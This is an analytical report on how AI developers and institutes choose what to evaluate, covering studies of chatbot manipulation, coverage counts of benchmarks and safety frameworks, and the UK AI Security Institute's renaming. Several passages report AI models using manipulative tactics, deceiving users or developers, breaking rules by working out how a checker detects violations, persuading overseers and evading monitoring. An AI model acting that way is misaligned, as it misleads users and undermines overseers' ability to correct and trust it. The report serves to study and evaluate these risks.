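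The experiments provide the least evidence about the oversight of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues name AI systems' influence over their human auditors as a danger but did not test it. The experts in their study did the persuading, so the results do not show whether expert listeners are harder to persuade. A safety reviewer has been warned, can check claims and can ask colleagues, whereas a paid survey participant has no particular reason to resist. But a reviewer may have to work with a model for months, and the volume of claims that overwhelmed survey participants could overwhelm her too.

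### A test of harm to users

Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, come closer to measuring what matters to an evaluator concerned with individuals. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, money and health.

In the financial studies, participants divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one fund, while others read cards that favoured one fund. Afterwards everyone could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. The health studies used the same design with two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

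In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue its hidden goal. In the other, they gave it the goal without that instruction and forbade it to deceive. A second AI model checked the replies in the policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had not. Because the model had a hidden goal in both versions, neither figure shows how often it would use these tactics in ordinary use.

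On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did. Telling it to manipulate more than tripled its use of manipulative tactics but made no detectable difference to the results. On money, the model changed more minds than the cards and led more people to stake their bonus. Telling it to manipulate helped only to strengthen views that people already held or were neutral about. On health, the model changed more minds than the cards only when told to manipulate. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a pass in one of those countries may be weak evidence about users in India.

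Whether the policy result is reassuring depends on the referent. An official concerned with an election's outcome can take some comfort from it, because fear and guilt seem to add little to ordinary argument. An evaluator concerned with users may object to the tactics themselves. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm", meaning that trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. By that standard, 30.3% is a bad result even if every participant ignored the model.

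The studies could not measure serious harm, because it would be unethical for researchers to talk people out of their savings. Neither fund was clearly a bad choice, so steering someone towards one of them shows influence rather than harm. Such conversations are also too short to make anyone dependent on a chatbot, which emotional-reliance tests and longer trials are better suited to examine. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs ethically, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents.

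### Testing influence over overseers

A direct test of manipulation under the species referent would use working safety reviewers. Researchers could give 40 reviewers the files on 20 AI systems, ten of them with a planted fault, and let half of the reviewers question a model that had been told to get every system approved. If those reviewers approved more faulty systems than the others did, the model would fail the test. The main difficulty is recruitment. Survey websites can't supply tens of thousands of safety reviewers, and a test with 40 people would miss a small effect.

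Tests of deception are related but measure something else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how outside testers placed the model in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception. In some, they checked whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done. They found a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was bad at stealth and solved one of four challenges. In one of the four, the model works in customer support and can finish faster by breaking rules if it works out how an automatic checker detects violations.

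A model can fail such tests and still be dangerous to an overseer, because hiding a fault from a checker is a different skill from convincing an overseer that the fault doesn't matter. An overseer persuaded in this way has all the facts and still makes the wrong decision.

### OpenAI's category leaves and returns

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the five criteria for a tracked category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The British researchers were still collecting data at the time, and they later found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were the two most persuasive models in their sample.

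The framework's severity threshold helps explain the decision. Changing someone's opinion does not directly kill anyone, and the path from a persuasive chatbot to mass death is long and hard to trace. But a stolen election's main harm is the loss of legitimate government, which a count of deaths or dollars does not measure.

OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with new legal requirements in mind. Manipulation is one of the EU Code's four named risks but is not on California's list of causes, so the Code is the most likely reason for its return. OpenAI did not restore the category to the Preparedness Framework.

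OpenAI defines manipulation risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are coordinated campaigns, such as election interference. Its framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where the approach is still exploratory. It therefore doesn't specify what result would count as a failure on a manipulation test.

The company's reason is that safeguards around the whole system, such as monitoring after release, often address these risks better than testing the model beforehand. This is a good argument when the referent is the state. A message in favour of lower taxes looks the same whether a local volunteer or a foreign agency asked for it. An influence operation shows up as a pattern across requests, such as 500 accounts requesting similar messages at the same hours. That pattern does not exist until people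 use the model, so testing before release cannot detect it.

Even so, monitoring can only partly protect elections. OpenAI can watch only its own services. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by adding a second model to choose its replies. An investigation that ends after polling day may also come too late to matter. If OpenAI tested a new model beforehand, it would at least know how persuasive the model is, and therefore how closely to watch it.

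The argument is weaker for individual users. Monitoring can reveal a user in distress, but a search for coordinated campaigns will not find one widower whose chatbot keeps him from seeing his friends. Ordinary records also have no control group, so they cannot show whether he would have made the same choices without the chatbot. A trial like the one by Akbulut and colleagues can, but only for harms mild enough to test.

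Monitoring after release starts too late to protect the oversight of AI, because a model can talk a reviewer into approving it before the public can use it. Her colleagues may also have to judge the monitoring results after talking with the same model. OpenAI covers part of this problem under loss of control, where the second tier includes a model that can hide flaws from expert reviewers or evade monitoring. Open persuasion of a reviewer doesn't fit that description or the examples of coordinated campaigns very well.

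### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. It introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and the current wording is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if more severe, large-scale harm could reasonably be expected as a result. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind calls its approach exploratory.

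The threshold belongs to the framework's section on misuse, so its threat model requires someone who uses the AI to cause harm. This suits the state referent, but it leaves out a chatbot that, without anyone intending it, makes users feel guilty because guilt keeps them talking. The framework also has a lower level for weapons, which covers significant but less than severe harm, but none for manipulation. The ability to evade human oversight appears in a separate section on misalignment.

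Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model at this threshold. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself. Journalists and election officials can expose a propaganda campaign, but a person alone with a chatbot has fewer defences and may find the harm harder to notice because it is slow.

To test Gemini 3 Pro against the threshold, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people. 421 talked with a model that had been told to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, and the other 189 read flashcards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the largest effect as an odds ratio of 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and its successor. If 20 in 100 people changed their belief after reading the cards, that ratio would mean about 47 in 100 did after talking with the model. Google DeepMind says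 this is below the level at which it would raise an alert, but the model card does not give that level, so readers cannot tell how far below it the result was. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a newer model.

xAI relies on a much cheaper test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a game in which the model has 15 turns to make another AI model say a secret word without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. Yet Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders, and as a group these beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. The game measures whether a model can steer another machine towards a word. People in the British experiments changed their minds mostly because the AI gave them a great many claims,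 which is no help in the game.

### Passing and failing at once

Gemini 3 Pro shows how one model can get different verdicts. It stayed well within its developer's manipulation threshold because it was not significantly better at changing beliefs than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. An official worried about election interference could accept these results.

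Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Because the threshold concerns misuse, the company relied mainly on how well the manipulation worked, not on how often the model tried it. An evaluator who counted attempts against users would have concluded that the model had got worse. In the test of risks to AI oversight, the model tended to deceive in some circumstances but passed mainly because it was bad at stealth, so a more skilful successor with the same tendency might not pass.

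A change that improves one result may not improve the others. Training the model never to use fear or guilt would better protect users, but the model might sway just as many voters, because those tactics made no detectable difference in the policy studies. Limiting the model to short, slow replies would probably make it less persuasive about politics, and perhaps less able to overwhelm a safety reviewer with claims. It would do little to protect a lonely user, since a chatbot can use a single sentence to make someone feel guilty for leaving.

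## What counts of existing evaluations show

The tests described so far are individual cases, so they cannot show which harms developers usually test for. Researchers try to find out through coverage studies, which count the kinds of harm that existing evaluations or reports address. Two large ones from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In one, researchers found that AI developers report little about social harms such as bias. In the other, researchers looked at public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, and found tens of thousands of questions about bias and almost none about weapons or loss of control.

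### What developers report about social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly papers and public rankings by outsiders. They checked each for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

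- 0: nothing, or only a generic remark.
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for bias".
- 2: a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the test and perhaps repeat it.

A developer could also earn a 1 for environmental and financial costs by naming the type of chip and the running time, which would let a reader estimate those costs.

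Developers' average score was 0.77, and outsiders' was 2.64. These averages measure slightly different things, because a developer that publishes nothing about privacy scores 0 for it, while an academic who publishes nothing about it is left out of the privacy average. In their release reports, developers said nothing in two-thirds of cases and averaged about 0.56 overall. The 0.77 figure presumably includes their later reports, which tended to be fuller. In the other third of cases, the release reports averaged about 1.7, so the zeros for unreported cases account for more than half of the gap between the release reports and the outsiders' work.

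The choice of sources also favoured the outsiders. Besides public rankings, Reuel and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers. These nearly always have a methods section, and a good account of the method raises a score from 2 to 3.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
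| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they depend on the developer to find out what the people who filtered its training data earned. Half of the outsiders' results concern sensitive content, so their work also covers the seven subjects very unevenly.

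Developers' reporting has also become thinner. The averages below combine the study's quarterly figures for release reports.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 36 | 11 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| All seven subjects | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

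Part of the decline could come from new developers who never reported much, but some established ones also began reporting less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

Scores appear to recover in the last quarter, except on the environment, but it is too early to call this a new trend because the quarter includes only 11 models. Changing one model's bias score from 0 to 3 would raise the quarter's average by 0.27, so three detailed reports could explain the whole rise from the previous quarter.

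The scores seem fairly reliable. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring, and when two of them independently scored the same 390 items, they gave the same score 85% of the time. The scope is a larger limitation, because Reuel and colleagues looked only at what a developer can assess without knowing how people will use the model, and left out effects on society such as inequality.

*Position* (2026), a paper about AI-generated sexual images of children, includes a smaller and newer count, an audit of the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Of the generators that had a model card or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety and sexual images of children. Several generators, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public card. The paper acknowledges that companies may have safeguards they do not document, but parents have no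 way to check for these.

### What public benchmarks ask

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted the questions in six benchmarks. They chose five from those used by five large developers, leaving out benchmarks about coding and mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly nine-tenths of the 194,955 questions come from two benchmarks: MMLU, which contains exam questions on 57 subjects, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which uses short stories about stereotypes.

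The researchers compared almost 200,000 benchmark questions with a list from the EU's Code of Practice, which names 13 capabilities and nine propensities that matter for systemic risk. An AI model did most of the labelling because reading every question would have taken people far too long. The researchers first drew a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and experts marked every capability and propensity that each question tested. For a fifth of the sample, more than one expert marked each question, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set.

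They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of questions and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Gemini reached a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which researchers usually consider good. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same sample to choose the model and to report how well it did.

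| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make things up) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
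| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The last column averages six shares, one for each benchmark, so that MMLU's size doesn't determine the result. Hallucination, for example, accounts for about 7% of the bias benchmark and 93% of TruthfulQA, a small benchmark built to catch falsehoods. One question can test several things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

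The figure for hallucination is the least informative of these. Most of it comes from MMLU, where almost any factual question can count as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. But a model that answers wrongly may lack the knowledge rather than be making something up, like a pupil who has forgotten the date of a battle. Because of this limitation, which Prandi and colleagues acknowledge, their result does not mean that developers spend three-fifths of their effort on hallucination.

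The AI model labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as tests of hallucination. The exam consists of difficult academic questions, and the matching totals seem to reflect how the model assigns labels more than any foresight by the exam's designers. The model may have attached both labels to the same questions. Prandi and colleagues, however, take the first number as a sign that the designers were looking ahead.

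The zero counts are probably right, although the check against the experts doesn't prove it. Even if 200 of the 194,955 questions had been about evading oversight, a sample of 597 would on average have contained fewer than one, so the experts had little chance to see whether the AI model would recognise such a question. The exam format is a better reason to believe the zeros, because multiple-choice questions can test whether a model knows what oversight is but not whether it would hide from its overseers.

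### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Reuel and colleagues | Prandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Reports on seven subjects | Questions in six public benchmarks |
| Where the categories came from | Research on AI's social impact | The EU's list for systemic risk |
| Whose safety the categories mostly concern | Individuals | States and humanity, with some categories for individuals |
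| What they left out | Joint reports by developers and specialists, such as AISI and METR, on subjects such as biosecurity | Specialised and often confidential tests by groups such as METR |
| Main gap | Developers report little about social harms | Public benchmarks contain little about catastrophic ones |

Both findings can be true because Prandi and colleagues counted questions, while Reuel and colleagues scored each report on each subject. The bias benchmark has 58,492 questions, which is 30% of the total that Prandi and colleagues counted. But a developer can run the whole benchmark automatically and publish the result as one number, which would earn a 2 for one subject in one report on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used.

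Counting questions understates dangerous-capability testing. AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, but it would count as a single task under Prandi and colleagues' method. Neither study would include it, because Reuel and colleagues left out AISI's joint reports with developers, and Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests. Reuel and colleagues excluded the joint reports because those reports mostly cover other subjects, while Prandi and colleagues wanted to know what the common public benchmarks could prove to a regulator. Prandi and colleagues' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a benchmark listed as SecureBio, which is not among the six they chose. The shortage of weapons questions therefore partly reflects their choice of benchmarks.

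The way researchers group their categories can also make a harm appear better tested than it is. Prandi and colleagues estimate that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for weapons, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The first figure is so high because they count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people, and none of them resembles the experiments in which people talk to a model and then make a choice. A regulator who saw only the 88.2% figure might wrongly conclude that manipulation needs no further tests.

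Neither study can show whether developers do more to test for catastrophic harms or for social ones. That would require counting public benchmarks, developers' private tests and the work of specialist institutes together, on the same scale. There are also newer public benchmarks than the six that Prandi and colleagues studied. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys tests for AI agents, including some in which an agent gets a harmful task or reads hidden instructions from an attacker. It still identifies gaps in coverage and cautions against treating a missing test as evidence of safety.

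### Which risks company frameworks cover

Safety frameworks are a better guide to which results could stop a release, because developers use them to say when they will hold a model back. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in 2025. Counting the companies in their comparison gives the following totals.

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
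| Chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Autonomy, loss of control or automated AI research | 9 |
| Manipulation | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |

The most common entries are dangers to states or to humanity. The count for cyberattacks is generous because it includes Anthropic, which was still assessing the subject, and Cohere, which mentions malware. The risks with the clearest individual victims are the least common, and only NVIDIA and Cohere include any of them. Bengio and colleagues add that unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent get less emphasis than other prominent risks.

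*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

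Nine of the 12 companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet on its list. Meta did better on a related criterion about monitoring after release, because it promised periodic exercises with experts and said these might add entirely new subjects.

These scores also reflect a choice of referent. Stelling and colleagues suggest four kinds of risk that a framework should cover: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They name Google DeepMind as the only company that covers all four. Cohere, the only company in the comparison by Bengio and colleagues that lists child sexual exploitation, has the lowest overall score. The choice of risks probably explains little of that, since it is one of 65 criteria and Cohere did badly on most of the others.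 Still, a company that added discrimination to its framework would gain little in its score.

A company's rank depends on whether its framework or its social reporting is scored. Eleven of the 12 companies also appear in the study by Reuel and colleagues. Anthropic, first on its framework, averaged 0.51 for its release reports on social harms, slightly below the average of 0.56. Cohere, last on its framework, averaged 1.00, behind only Google and Meta. Across all eleven companies, the two sets of scores have practically no correlation (about 0.07). This is weak evidence of any general rule, because there are so few companies and some have only one model, but it is a good reason to distrust a single ranking of companies by "safety".

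Rankings can differ even when the subject is the same. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another group, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only what each framework contained, while AI Lab Watch looked at a broader range of safety practices. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, a connection the team discloses. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since, so the scores are a better guide to 2025 than to the present.

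### Why more testing cannot find what the list omits

More testing, which is easier now that AI models can write test prompts, would help a developer find the harms already on its list but not those missing from it. Suppose a chatbot can cause 100 kinds of harm and the developer's list has 80 of them. A thousand test prompts might reveal 72 of those 80, and a million might reveal them all. The developer's score would rise from 90% to 100%, but the other 20 harms would remain hidden.

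*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 81% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test only for known risks defined in advance, for instance with fixed prompts meant to produce abusive language.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the people a threat model was written for and the people who use the system. One of Gaikwad's examples is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. Researchers later found that the device missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More measurements of light-skinned volunteers would have made the calibration more precise without revealing the error.

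Gaikwad tested whether something similar happens with language by giving 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A translation program put the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another AI model judged whether each reply was safe. None of the 75 replies to the English requests was unsafe. Of the 375 replies to the translated requests, 35 (9.3%) were unsafe, with five to eight in each language. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 770 tests.

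The result is good evidence that a clean score in English does not carry over to other languages, at least for this model. It is much weaker evidence of how large the problem is. Even in English, zero out of 75 is consistent with a true rate of almost 5%. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies, and machine translation may have garbled some requests. The model was also small and far from the best available when Gaikwad published, and larger ones may do better.

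The experiment also supports only part of the argument. Software translated all 75 requests from the original English list, so automated testing found these failures easily, but only after somebody had thought of trying Yoruba. Omissions such as local slang, or a rumour that could start a riot in one particular city, would be harder to find because translating the English list would not produce them. Gaikwad argues that finding such harms usually takes someone who knows the place where they occur.

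Leaving languages out of an evaluation matters whichever security referent a developer has in mind. It endangers people who use the model in an untested language, and also a government that relies on the model's refusals, because a terrorist can write prompts in that language or use a program to translate them.

Developers can also learn from harms that happen after release and add them to the list. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In 2023, an earlier study of GPT-4 found that 79% of attempts to get round its refusals through other languages succeeded, far above the 9.3% here. Repairs made after release could explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and methods. Developers can repair only the problems they hear about, and databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they are unlikely to include a victim in a village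 whose local newspaper is in Bengali.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares three sources of evidence about AI risk. Model evaluations mainly reveal dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software. Incident records show harms that have already happened, and expert judgement is better suited to long-term dangers that have not yet occurred. Using all three makes it more likely that someone will notice an overlooked risk, but this works less well if the incident records and experts come from the same few countries as the evaluations.

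### What the counts leave out

None of these studies measures whether the tests are any good. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully developers and outsiders describe a test, so a detailed description of a useless test could earn a 3. Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for having a capability threshold, even one set too high to catch anything dangerous. The decline in reporting on bias is also ambiguous, because developers may have stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing the results. Users lose information either way, but developers lose it only if they stopped testing.

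The counts also don't measure money or staff time. Active Site's trial, in which 153 novices tried to complete biology tasks in a real laboratory, counts as one evaluation. It must have cost far more than running tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions, which a computer can do without supervision. Counting questions will therefore make bias look like the dominant concern, even though biological weapons might rank first by spending. Nobody has published a count of spending, and most of the figures would have to come from the developers.

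The influence of evaluations on release decisions is even harder to count. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the 12 frameworks had a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, which was among the frameworks' strongest features. But these procedures apply only to the risks that each framework covers.

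A coverage study would count each of two cases from earlier sections as one evaluation, though the developers responded to them very differently. OpenAI paused some of its training partly because of preliminary evidence that a model had reached its highest level of hacking ability. Anthropic changed the instructions on its website when it found that its newest models had become somewhat worse at conversations about suicide. Both responses may have been right, since new instructions can largely fix a chatbot's advice but cannot remove a model's ability to hack.

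Researchers would need to know which results the decision-makers saw, when they saw them and what they would have done without them to measure influence properly. Outsiders rarely get that information. They may not even learn that a test took place, because none of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference.

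## What else sets evaluation priorities

Nearly all the company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared cover cyberattacks, but very few cover discrimination. This is consistent with developers caring more about protecting states and humanity than about protecting individuals, but that choice of referent may describe the pattern without causing it. Developers could have reached the same priorities without considering whom to protect, because a computer can score a simulated break-in automatically and a developer whose model helps hackers may lose business customers.

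How to get developers to test for discrimination depends on why they leave it out. If they don't think it is their job to protect individuals, a public argument about whom to protect could change their tests. If nobody has a good test, funding research would do more.

### Five rival explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would point to the referent instead |
|---|---|---|
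| Ease of measurement | Testing for a harm takes off once someone builds a cheap test | Organisations ignore cheap tests for some victims and pay for expensive ones for others |
| Legal duty | Testing starts when a law names the harm | Testing starts well before any law |
| Commercial and reputational interest | Companies test for what could cost them customers, and non-profits test for other things | Companies and non-profits with the same referent test for the same harms |
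| Available expertise | Subjects follow whoever the organisation has already hired | The organisation picks a subject and then recruits for it |
| Political climate | Priorities change with the government, while methods and staff stay the same | Priorities survive a change of government |

Some earlier cases fit one row well. OpenAI's decision to stop routine evaluations for nuclear risk fits ease of measurement, and its return to evaluating manipulation after the EU's Code of Practice fits legal duty.

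The choice of security referent is generally hard to separate from other explanations for evaluation priorities, because it can influence those other factors too. Lawmakers choose whom to protect when they write a list of risks. An institute focused on national security might hire biologists, then test for biological risks three years later because it has the staff to do so.

The best evidence would come from an organisation that changed its referent and nothing else. Britain came fairly close in February 2025.

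### The British institute's new name

The institute started with a broad remit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out four areas for early tests: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological harm, privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", so it had at least two security referents from the start.

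On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start".

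Those assurances are hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which included biased outputs on the list. They make more sense if the institute had already moved away from work on bias, as its publications suggest.

"Security" in this announcement covers harms to individuals as well as to the state. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child abuse imagery. But he mostly distinguishes harms that have an attacker from harms that don't, and the new focus excludes cases like that of a woman whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job.

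Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He also warned of risks from "the models themselves", so the attacker need not be human. The official reason for excluding bias was that other parts of his department would deal with it, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance.

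### What the institute published before and after

A year before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described a test of bias in career advice. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a model play a friend who recommends a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure was 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian. This is a good test for the individual referent because the two careers could lead to very different earnings.

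In the same document, however, the institute said its next social evaluations would concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people know and believe. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist, was to lead this work. The institute also said it had chosen its first subjects partly because it had expertise in them or could find partners who did. The move away from bias therefore began under the previous, Conservative government, which makes expertise a more likely explanation than politics.

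AISI's blog lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from the renaming to the end of October 2026. The table classifies them based on their titles and summaries, so some classifications are debatable.

| Main subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on people, such as persuasion | 1 | 4 |
| Other social effects, such as changes in work | 0 | 3 |
| Crime, including fraud and child abuse images | 0 | 3 |
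| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 | 8 |
| Biology, chemistry and help with science | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control, including AI that cheats or evades monitoring | 2 | 17 |
| Safeguards, methods, partnerships and other news | 20 | 35 |

Social effects (the first two rows) rose from 4% of posts to 10%. The earlier period had only one such post, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign of a fall. None of the 72 later posts is mainly about bias.

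The largest increase was in loss of control, from 8% to 24%, while cyber subjects rose from 4% to 11%. This is odd for an institute that had just tied itself more closely to national security. The most likely reason, which the five explanations leave out, is that the danger itself grew. AISI reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A few of the later posts also discuss the institute's own accident in July 2026.

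The number of blog posts is a poor measure of effort, because the large persuasion study and a partnership announcement each count as one post. Secrecy also distorts the count. The AI Security Institute declined to give details of its work on dual-use science, which covers dangerous biology and chemistry, in *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025). The two posts in the dual-use science row are therefore little indication of how much of this work it does.

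The agenda shows that AISI's social research continued. It added "Societal Resilience" as a new activity for 2025, to study problems such as overreliance on AI and labour market disruption. One reason AISI gave for setting up a team on the subject was that chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm. Another team planned to test whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms people's wellbeing. AISI was therefore planning to evaluate career advice again, but for whether it helps people rather than whether it depends on their parents' income.

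The institute justified this work partly in security terms. Its researchers wrote that manipulation could erode individual autonomy and, at scale, cause "large-scale social instability". They described a game in which a detective chats with another player to work out that player's gender. An AI system plays either role and may try to deceive. The researchers called the behaviours the game tests a critical link in the chain towards loss of control. The same study could therefore be relevant to the security of an individual, a state and humanity.

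The renaming seems to have had less effect on subjects that could be described as security problems. The researchers may have just relabelled the same subjects or, more charitably, manipulation may matter to all three referents. But ministers could have described discrimination as a security problem too, since it can cause unrest, so their choice to single it out looks political.

### Critics and defenders

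Critics reacted quickly to the institute's renaming in 2025. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with a defence ministry laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and security uses of models whose own weaknesses could endanger the country. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the renaming to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, and took both as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation.

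The critics were right about bias, but the institute has not so far given up on social effects altogether. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit" and listed the persuasion study among the year's achievements.

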